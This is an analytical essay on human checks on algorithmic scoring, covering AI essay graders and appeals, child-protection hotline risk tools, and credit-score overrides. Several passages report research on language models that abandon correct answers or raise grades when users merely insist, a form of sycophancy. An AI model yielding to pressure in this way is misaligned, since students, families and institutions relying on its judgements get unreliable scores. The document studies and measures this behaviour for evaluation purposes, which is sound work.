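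David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told the Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results concerned him but were not decisive evidence that the engine was lowering scores. He worries more that people will gradually stop checking it.

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically had a person rescore a student's essay when the student is one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, does not require this until 2027–28, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. These rescores no longer depend on a family or district spotting the case and paying for it. But the rule helps only students just below a line. A student who passed because the engine scored the essay a point too high keeps the pass. That is probably the kinder mistake, but correcting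 errors in only one direction will push pass rates up.

A bigger correction in September 2026 involved answers a word, number or phrase long, which the engine doesn't score. Experts might decide, for instance, to accept "ferst" for "first". Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after a review of more than 1.6 million exams. Nobody had to appeal, so the review could reach students whose schools had never noticed a problem.

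### The Massachusetts error that a teacher noticed

Appeals are better at revealing that a scoring system has a fault than at showing how large the fault is. In Massachusetts, an AI system scores the essays in the state's MCAS school tests, and people also score 10% of them as a check. The state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some of the scores didn't fit the essays.

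Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025) that two essay scores were off by one and two points. She rescored a third essay from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state education department confirmed that it learned of the problem during the period for checking scores. Its contractor found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, and rescored them.

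If the faulty essays were spread evenly, the human check would have included about 140 of them among its 75,000 essays, too few to change the average agreement rate much. Sorting the checked essays by the gap between the machine and human scores might have revealed the essays scored zero that deserved a 6.

Students don't always appeal when a fault lowers their marks. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel where AI examined 247 students on programs they had submitted. Students could appeal by email, and teaching assistants decided the appeals by reading the transcript and the code. Only 21 students appealed, but a file fault had lowered students' scores in 148 of 216 code reviews. The staff corrected it for everyone. If they had corrected only the appealed grades, most of the affected students would have kept the wrong score.

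### A course where the model also decided the appeals

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes AI-PAT, a tool that uses language models to grade work and resolve appeals. It graded a programming course with nine quizzes, a midterm and a final at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Students wrote their answers by hand and then typed them up. A model graded each answer against a rubric and wrote feedback.

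A student who disagreed with a grade could submit an objection through an online form. The system then gave a model the question, the rubric, the answer, the first evaluation and the objection. The model replied and could change the grade. A regrade like this doesn't provide the human intervention that data protection law requires in some cases.

Students filed 185 appeals against about 850 graded papers, and 137 of them (74%) changed the grade. The average appealed grade rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Quiz grades rose most, by about 15 points, probably because each quiz had only one question, so a single misjudgement could sharply lower the grade.

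Aytutuldu and colleagues treat the revisions as a sign that the first grades were inconsistent. Some of those grades were surely wrong, since students complained of getting zero for partly correct answers. But the same figures could come from a model that raises grades simply because students complain. Nobody had a human re-mark the appealed papers, and nobody submitted appeals against grades known to be right, though both checks would have taken fairly little work.

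Even after the appeals, 43 of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the course opposed using the tool again, and none expressed confidence in its fairness.

### Do language models keep a correct judgement?

Researchers call the habit of giving way to a user sycophancy. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested it on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then faced a different answer taken from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, so switching was a mistake, and in the rest the challenge was correct.

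| How the model met the other answer | Switched when first right | Switched when first wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 points |
| Formal follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 points |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 points |
| A user's blunt "The answer should be X" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 points |

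The blunt objection was by far the most persuasive, though it contained no reasons. The models did best when they compared the two answers side by side.

Newer models are much firmer, at least on questions with a checkable answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models a question and then pushed a wrong or one-sided answer three times without offering evidence. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up conceding well-known facts in 1.3% of conversations. They gave in on 29.7% of hard logic puzzles and endorsed users' personal choices, such as decisions about their own wellbeing, 77.0% of the time. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

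Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave up the right answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, compared with 35.5% for puzzles they couldn't solve. Yang and colleagues call the first a flip and the second deference. Two of the models also ran with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded any puzzle in those runs.

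Yang and colleagues did not test grading, and it isn't obvious where an essay score belongs on this scale. A model can check whether a program compiles or whether an essay mentions a source, but it has no equally quick way to check whether an essay's organisation deserves a 2 or a 4. On contested policy questions, where no answer was checkable, one model endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and another in 51.4%. A university would therefore have to test the model it uses, with its own rubric and prompt.

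The study is also limited because, whenever a question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score on those questions. The Greek experiment had the opposite limitation, since every first mark was wrong.

### Always yielding and never yielding

The last column of the table avoids this problem. Kim and Khashabi call it the correction rate:

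correction rate = P(switch | first answer wrong) − P(switch | first answer right)

An AI grader's handling of appeals can be measured by the share of wrong scores it changes minus the share of correct scores it changes. A grader that accepts every objection gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects every objection gets 0 − 0 = 0, because in both cases the outcome of an appeal doesn't depend on whether the original score was wrong.

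The models that faced the blunt objection were close to the first extreme. If one in five appealed scores were wrong, a grader that switched as often as those models did would change 79% of the appealed scores. Only 23% of the changed scores would have been wrong, barely more than the 20% expected from changing scores at random. With side-by-side comparison, 31% of the changed scores would have been wrong.

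The same thing can happen with a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer of the receipts essay types that it deserves a 5, and the program agrees and changes its 2 to a 5. She may take this as a second opinion, but a program that always yields would have agreed to a 1 as well. The file now shows matching human and machine scores, so a rule that flags large gaps between them won't flag this essay. The system should therefore keep its first score on record, even if it later changes the score.

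A program that repeats its point about weak organisation whatever she writes is no more useful. If she explained that the scanner had cut off the last page, the score would still be 2, and she would soon stop giving explanations.

### A test with reasons and without them

A grader should change its score for a relevant reason, not for insistence alone. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) test models on both counts in *FIGS*, a set of 500 simulated conversations. A model fails if it abandons a well-supported position because the user insists, is upset or claims seniority, or if it keeps its position after the user supplies good evidence against it. They criticise an earlier benchmark for counting every changed answer as sycophancy. They also judge sympathy separately, so a model can acknowledge a student's disappointment and still get credit for leaving the mark unchanged.

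An institution could run a similar test on essays whose scores experts have already agreed on. It would give the model the right first score for some essays and the wrong one for others, then send each essay back several times with different objections.

| Objection | What a good grader does |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to grade again | Sets the baseline |
| "This deserves a 5", repeated | Gives the same scores as the baseline |
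| "I need a 5 for my scholarship" | Gives the same scores as the baseline |
| "The third paragraph answers the objection you said was missing", and it does | Raises the score if the rubric gives credit for this |
| The same claim, but the paragraph doesn't | Gives the same scores as the baseline |

The baseline matters because a second reading can correct a mistake even if the student gives no reason, and a model may grade the same essay differently on two occasions. Only the change beyond the baseline is an effect of the objection, and AI-PAT gives no such baseline for its 74%.

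The false claim in the last row is likely to be the hardest to handle, because the model has to check it against the essay instead of judging how reasonable the objection sounds. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that it could help to start a new session and show the model both positions side by side, without presenting either as a user's complaint.

The model cannot check some relevant reasons for an appeal. If a student says that a page is missing from the scan, the model cannot confirm or fairly dismiss this, so the appeal needs a person who can look at the original.

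## Child protection hotlines that score families

A family reported to a child protection hotline usually can't appeal its score the way a student can appeal a mark, because the family often never learns about the report if the agency decides not to investigate. The main check on a wrong score is therefore the worker who reads it. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation is intrusive and sometimes traumatic.

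### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A call worker hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether to screen the referral in, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. The tool produces a single number from hundreds of items of county data on the people involved, covering past child welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.

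The tool uses two models to score a referral, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). For each child on the referral, one model predicts the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and the other predicts the chance of a further referral. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the historical cases. The worker sees only the highest score across all the children and both models, with no explanation.

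Neither model predicts whether the allegation is true. The child welfare system itself also decides placement, so a model trained on placements partly learns the system's past decisions.

In a hypothetical referral, a boy has a placement score of 12 and a re-referral score of 19, and his sister's scores are lower. The worker sees a score of 19 and can still screen the family out on her own. But if the boy's placement score were 18 or more, the tool would label the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker would need a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

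Despite its name, the label is a way to contest the worker's decision. It applies only to decisions not to investigate, because the rule puts no such obstacle in the way of a worker who wants to investigate a family with a score of 2. This treats failing to investigate as a worse mistake than investigating unnecessarily. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical study of the values built into the tool, cites an argument that when governments buy algorithms from outside developers, the developers' design choices become policy without meeting the standards that policy should meet.

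The mandatory label also makes it clear that a worker who screens out a case with that label is overriding the tool. A score alone, such as 12, doesn't recommend a decision, so screening out a family with that score isn't clearly an override.

Workers screened in only 66% of the cases that carried the label, so they overrode it in about a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report how many other overrides supervisors refused, or how many workers chose not to request one.

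### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For its first two and a half years, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. Some of its live database queries returned zero when the records held a different value, so a family with a long history could appear to have a short one. Workers didn't know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019 (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). Most scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

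An ideal experiment would show workers false scores at random. That would be unethical with real children, but the fault did something similar by accident. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw. They used referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

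Workers treated families with the same displayed score differently depending on whether that score was correct, so they were not following the tool blindly.

| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, which was right or too high | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

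The investigations mostly supported the workers' judgment. Among investigated families in the 11–15 band, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they screened in overestimated families at about the same rate as correctly scored ones. This is plausibly because an earlier injury gives a worker something definite to act on, while nothing in a file clearly shows that a family is safer than its score.

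Workers' responses to the mandatory label allow a rough estimate of the correction rate that Kim and Khashabi used for language models, which is the share of wrong outputs changed minus the share of right ones changed. Overriding at random would give a rate of zero. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels. Their override rate for correct labels isn't published, but they screened out 29% of all the cases that should have had the label, whether or not it appeared. If they screened out the same share of the cases where it did appear, the correction rate was about 14 points.

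So the overrides were better than random, but the county still investigated 57% of the families who got the label by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been warranted. A child with a true placement score of 17 may well need a visit, and the county screened in about 45% of all the referrals in the study.

### Did workers notice that the scores were wrong?

The fault replaced real entries with zeros, so it mostly lowered the scores of families who had something in their records. Workers could still open those records and read the correct entries. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore shows that workers used information other than the score, but not that they noticed anything odd about the score itself. An office that ignored the tool completely could have produced the same gap.

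The tool had some influence on Allegheny's workers. The overall screen-in rate hardly changed after the county introduced it, but workers screened in more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones for investigation. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Introducing the tool raised the screen-in rate for this group by 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with another finding. Within the same group, the rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. The tool may have prompted workers to read the records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly underestimated cases for a difference to show.

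The recalculated scores also reflect some hindsight. A few mismatches arose because the records changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation can reveal this, so screening a family in could itself raise the recalculated score and make the worker look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault, and they are probably right, but any resulting bias would tend to make the workers look better.

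De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that workers coped well because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this in the records of 76 call workers from December 2016 to December 2019. They counted 11 as senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after. Another 16 were regular staff who started later, and the remaining 49 were mostly temporary.

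The senior workers screened in more families at every score, even after the study adjusted for the type of allegation and other case details. Newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely. But the study found no evidence that senior workers compensated better for the fault.

With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also had no good measure of what later happened to the children, so it can't show whether the senior workers' extra investigations were wise. The study raises a practical concern about turnover. As people who learned to screen without a score leave, the office may come to agree with the tool more often, and the override rate would fall even if the tool hadn't improved.

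### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) linked hotline decisions to hospital records, which made it possible to measure what the Allegheny studies couldn't. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

The county makes its decisions in teams of about five workers, who meet on weekday mornings and must all agree. A computer randomly chose the households whose scores the team could see. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20, but it predicted only whether the county would remove the child within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Teams could choose whether to use the score, and no score made a supervisor's approval necessary. Teams wrote the score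 down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs. Counting began 30 days after the referral.

| Outcome | Without a score | Effect of access | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 | 0.046 |
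| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −0.034 | −0.065 to −0.003 | 0.068 |

The second row shows a 21% fall in injury visits, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The more usual 95% interval would just include no effect.

These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. All six moved in the right direction, but none was significant at the 5% level by itself. Access to the score had no detectable effect on later referrals or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

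The tool had larger effects on groups of children who suffered more harm without it, but the estimates by group are less certain. The table splits the effect on the harm index in two, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Children in the group | Effect on everyone else | Extra effect on the group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | −0.038 | −0.23 (−0.97 to 0.51) |
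| Hispanic children | 816 | −0.025 | −0.15 (−0.37 to 0.07) |
| Girls | 2,452 | −0.011 | −0.074 (−0.16 to 0.01) |
| Children in families on food stamps | 2,977 | −0.011 | −0.061 (−0.15 to 0.03) |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so the trial gives some reassurance that the tool didn't widen these gaps in harm, except for Black children, for whom the estimate is too imprecise.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

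Teams with the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it. Both groups screened in roughly 30% of children, with little difference between those with high and low scores. It is unclear how the tool could have reduced harm if teams didn't act on its ranking.

Grimon and Mills argue that having the score changed which families the teams chose to investigate at each score level. When teams had the score, the children they screened out later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those screened out without it, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without the score. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so the difference probably comes from which children the teams sent them to visit.

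The teams' written notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised the family's history but contained nothing about the new allegation, so having it may have freed the team to discuss what had changed. With a score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "immediate" or "prior".

I find this plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers drew up the word lists themselves. The list about time includes words for the past, so some of the increase could be extra talk about history that the score already covered.

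The benefit appeared almost entirely in difficult cases, presumably because the team didn't need help with easy ones. The difficult cases involved children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, whose discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or who had recently been in hospital for a relevant reason.

The trial also offers an indirect test of Allegheny's approval rule. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. A rule requiring investigation of top scorers might have protected some children whom teams without the score missed, but teams with the score seem to have found most of those children anyway. The difference has a p-value of 0.07 and concerns a small group, so it's a weak reason to abolish such a rule, though a slightly better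 reason not to assume the rule is needed.

### Do overrides narrow racial gaps?

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a study of risk scores used before trial, cites research suggesting that child welfare workers' overrides may reduce racial disparities. Judges' overrides seem to increase them by more often favouring white defendants.

A researcher can't show that overrides narrow a gap without knowing what the gap would have been without them. Neither Allegheny nor the Colorado county ever made decisions by score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when workers had no tool. The gaps were smaller when workers used the tool than under the rule, though some of those differences are imprecisely estimated.

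A smaller gap in investigations isn't necessarily fairer. Hispanic and low-income children in the trial suffered more harm when workers had no score, so extra investigations might have helped them. Grimon and Mills estimate that the simulated rule wouldn't have further reduced harm to these children, but their estimate depends on assumptions about how much investigations help.

In the Allegheny records, Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers screened in Black children more often than white children at almost every shown score. This gap alone does not show that workers were biased, because the fault was more likely to give white children scores that were too high. A worker who went by the correct records would therefore have screened in fewer white children at the same shown score. Once the analysis accounted for the fault and the details of each case, race no longer explained the gap.

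Cheng and Chouldechova object that earlier research compared overall screening rates without such adjustments and reached different conclusions. However, their own adjustments include the type of allegation and whether the caller was legally required to report. If people report Black families more readily for some allegations than for others, these adjustments hide part of the unfairness.

There is better evidence that seeing a score can change how workers treat Black children, but it comes from very few children. In the Colorado trial, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. Some of the groups compared had only a couple of dozen children. The preregistered analysis, which uses the exact score instead of dividing children at the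 median, found no significant change. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool arrived. They concluded that the tool neither significantly reduced the disparity nor made it worse.

### What workers say when they disagree with a score

Records of decisions don't reveal what a worker was thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after a similar tool was introduced there. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, and the teams could see a score for some of them.

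The county told its teams to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before looking up the score, and then to factor the score into their final decision. Some teams made a game of guessing the score.

Workers noted when the score agreed with them and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view. Agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a wrong score that supported a wrong decision would have gone unquestioned.

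Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which workers could have used to interpret the 12, but the teams discussed only the score. Teams tended to get middling scores in the same cases where they were unsure and wanted help.

When a score contradicted hotline staff, they explained it away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old events, was too sensitive to things like a parent's drinking, or couldn't account for the circumstances. In one case, the team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

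Some of these explanations were good. The tool did leave out the current report, so its score couldn't reflect a new injury or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Others were guesses, and some were mistaken. For example, workers expected high scores for families with criminal records, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. The transcripts don't include what happened to the children afterwards, so readers can't tell from them which workers had a sound reason and which were defending a decision they had already made.

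A high score changed the team's decision only twice, both times towards more investigation. In one referral, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered whether some cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, which alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. Neither score reflected anything in the new allegation, so its value was in prompting the team to re-examine its own doubts.

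Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores and decisions were related and found no significant link. They take this as support for the view that scores rarely made workers reconsider. But the sample is so small that, given the published standard error, the odds of an investigation could have been three times as high for a family scoring 20 as for a family scoring 1. The link was also just as flat in Grimon and Mills's trial, even though access to the score seems to have made a difference to children there. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the regression, although the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

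The order of review may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In the trial, teams heard the allegation and saw the score before they deliberated, so the score could influence their discussion. Teams in Douglas County saw it only when their discussion was nearly over. The counties also differed in other ways, and no study has directly compared the two orders in child protection teams.

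### Small effects in other counties

Other field evidence from child protection is less impressive than the trial. Eiermann and colleagues took their transcripts from a larger randomised trial. They report that workers in that trial with access to a score were slightly more likely than those without one to investigate high-risk cases, and no more or less likely to investigate low-risk ones.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found nearly the opposite in another large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see a score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study covers about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one child on one referral, but the main regressions use only 6,845. They conclude that access to the scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk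 families, had no effect on investigations of high-risk families, and mattered less over time.

In the regression with the most controls, using the tool was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for families in the "low" risk band and about 2 points lower for those in the "very low" band. The difference between these two estimates is significant only at the 10% level.

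The comparison of mornings with afternoons is also shaky. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. That 11-point gap is slightly larger than the 9-point effect in the regression with the most controls, and in the opposite direction. Haim and Vaithianathan have no records from before the tool arrived of which sessions took place in the morning, so they can't check whether the difference already existed. Vaithianathan also helped to develop the Colorado trial's tool, which gives her an interest in the results, although these results don't favor the tool.

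### Separating the score from the approval rule

None of these studies randomised overrides themselves, and each leaves a different part of the question open.

| Study | What it compares | What it leaves open about overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny fault | Decisions on right and wrong scores | Whether workers noticed the errors |
| Colorado trial | Harm to children with and without a score available | Which individual departures from the score were right |
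| Douglas County transcripts | Workers' reasons before and after seeing a score | Whether the reasons were good ones |
| Morning and afternoon teams | Decisions with and without a score available | Whether the changed decisions were better |

Allegheny introduced the score and the rule requiring a supervisor's approval together, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 58% to 71% came from each. Workers may have found the score persuasive or preferred not to ask a supervisor.

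Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county whose screen coloured each score from green to red, and where nobody needed approval to go against a colour. They compared families just above and just below each change of colour, who should otherwise be nearly identical. They found no effect at most boundaries, but teams investigated more families just past the point where orange turned to red. A strong label may therefore sway workers even when they are free to ignore it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could go further and have teams investigate high-risk families by default unless they give reasons not to.

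Allegheny could run the same comparison on its own records from those years. Families with placement scores of 17 and 18 differ very little in predicted risk, but only those with an 18 carried the label and needed a supervisor's approval. If workers screened out far fewer families with an 18, the label and the approval rule were probably responsible, and the county could then check hospital records to see whether the children were safer as a result.

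## Loan officers who can overrule a credit score

Lenders have used cut-offs like Allegheny's for decades, and they get clearer feedback than a child protection hotline because a borrower either repays or doesn't. The lenders in the SCHUFA case almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Other lenders let staff overrule the score, and US bank regulators have long expected those lenders to track how the resulting loans turn out.

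### How banks count overrides

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a cut-off, and normally approves applicants who reach it and refuses the rest. In *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, calls approving someone below the cut-off a low-side override and refusing someone above it a high-side override. The document is a chapter on credit cards from the FDIC's manual for examiners, and its text dates from 2007.

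The manual gives each kind its own rate:

low-side override rate = applicants below the cut-off who got credit ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

high-side override rate = applicants above the cut-off who were refused ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a credit card, and 8,000 of them reach the cut-off score. Loan officers refuse 200 of those 8,000 and approve 300 of the 2,000 who fall short. The overall override rate is 5%, but it is 2.5% for applicants who reached the cut-off (the high-side rate) and 15% for those who didn't (the low-side rate).

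The FDIC also sorts overrides by the reason for them. An informational override is based on something the score left out, such as a bankruptcy discovered later. A policy override follows a special rule the lender has made for certain applications. An intuitional override happens when someone prefers their own judgement to the model's.

A lender needs to record a reason code for each override so it can later tell which reasons were sound. *Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, advises against vague codes such as "miscellaneous". With precise codes, a bank might discover that borrowers approved because they had income not shown in their credit file repay well, while those approved as "long-standing customers" often default. It could then keep allowing overrides for the first reason but not the second.

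The bank finds this out by comparing how the loans perform. The FDIC expects managers to compare loans approved as exceptions with loans made within the guidelines. Managers often leave the exception code on an account even after the condition that triggered it has gone, because removing codes can distort the comparison. The OCC (1997), another US bank regulator, was already telling banks to review reports on how overrides performed.

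Examiners treat both very high and very low numbers of exceptions as warning signs. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), from the same manual, says that a high number of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, although a temporary rise may be justified while staff get used to a new system. A lack of exceptions may mean that the lending policy is too general to set clear limits. A university that never records an override could have the same problem if its rubric is so loose that almost any score fits.

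### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

The bank can compare defaults only among people who got a loan. The table continues the example of the 10,000 applicants and assumes that the bank loses money on any group with a default rate above 12%.

| Override | People | Defaults if officers judge well | Defaults if officers judge badly | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-side (approved) | 300 | 27 (9%) | 60 (20%) | The actual number |
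| High-side (refused) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) | Nothing |

After a year or two, the bank can tell whether its low-side overrides made money, but not whether the 200 refusals prevented heavy losses or turned away 190 people who would have repaid, because it never lent to any of the 200.

This gives officers a reason to be too strict, since an officer who refused every doubtful applicant would have an excellent repayment record. If she approves someone below the cut-off who then defaults, the mistake is recorded under her code, but nobody will ever know if she refuses someone who would have repaid.

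When lenders build a scoring model, they often use a partial remedy called reject inference, making assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. They can't check those assumptions without the missing outcomes, and the FDIC explains that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve its models, would cost too much.

FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides test them more directly by approving a small portion of those applicants anyway and seeing whether they repay. This should be cheaper than lending to rejected applicants in general, since these applicants all passed the cut-off. But the portion can't be too small. If the bank approved 40 of the 200 at random and 3 defaulted, the true default rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the bank would have to pool several batches to tell whether the rate was above or below 12%.

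The economists who studied bail judges had the same problem with detained defendants. A lender could use their solution only if applications reached its officers roughly at random and some officers approved almost everyone.

### When disagreeing with the algorithm helped

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, reports a lending experiment that used human-first review, as in Ghana. Human evaluators decided on each loan application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Arizona State University publicised the experiment with the message that a little scepticism towards AI leads to better loans.

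The experiment had four arms. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't.

| | Rationale hidden | Rationale shown |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Rich information | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |

The final decisions were better than either the humans or the algorithm made alone. The abstract gives no sample size or figure for the gain, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement would justify the evaluators' time. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a relatively small set of cases in which people corrected its mistakes.

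The most useful finding is that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when it contradicted itself, and that these overrides tended to help. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing factors that mostly point towards repayment. An evaluator can see that something is wrong there without having a better theory of credit risk.

Disagreements that arose because the human and the algorithm judged applicants differently did not add value. This helps explain why, according to Lu, too much disagreement made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator overrides 40 recommendations with contradictory reasons, and 25 of those recommendations are wrong. She has fixed 25 errors and made 15, which leaves 40. If she then overrides another 60 on a general feeling of doubt, and only 6 of those are wrong, she ends up with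 40 − 6 + 54 = 88 errors, compared with 50 if she had accepted every recommendation.

The university's account of the experiment is a bit misleading in saying that loan officers did better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. The experiment's four arms varied information and rationales, not encouragement. When the interviewer asked how the study had encouraged disagreement, Lu answered that it had varied whether evaluators saw the explanatory signals.

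Lu also told ASU News that seeing the rationale made overrides more selective and effective. However, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of Lu's research, reports that the rationale increased the value of collaboration when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had little. A plausible reason is that evaluators with little information have nothing to check the rationale against, so it can only persuade or confuse them.

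The companion experiment by Lu and Zhang, *1 + 1 > 2?*, supports the same conclusion. At a large Asian microloan company, evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate, apparently by connecting new details with others that had been overlooked. The rationales shown to essay reviewers mostly increased agreement with the AI. These two experiments suggest that such rationales might help more if reviewers had further evidence to compare them with.

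Lu says in the interview that collaboration reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who defaulted. This doesn't show that men and women, or any other groups, were treated more equally. In the companion experiment, gender gaps did shrink when evaluators had both rich information and explanations.

### People do worse than the machine in some lending

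*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found less support for human judgement. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans that went through the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on risky and complex ones, which are the cases people usually have in mind when they argue for keeping a human involved.

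This experiment compared people with a machine, whereas the microloan evaluators worked with one, so both results can be right. The gap was also larger at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible finding from a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers there added more to profits beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into a database), and less when they had conflicts of interest. But only approved loans earn profits, so this measure can't count the good customers whom officers turned away.

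### Suppliers who could move a slider

Most of these studies treat an override as a yes or a no, but *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested a finer adjustment. The lenders were 428 suppliers that together let close to 500,000 business customers pay later. All of them used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network predicted whether a customer would pay on time and recommended a credit line, the most the customer should owe.

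At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment. Both groups could still lend more or less than the recommended amount, within their employers' rules, so the trial compares more discretion with less.

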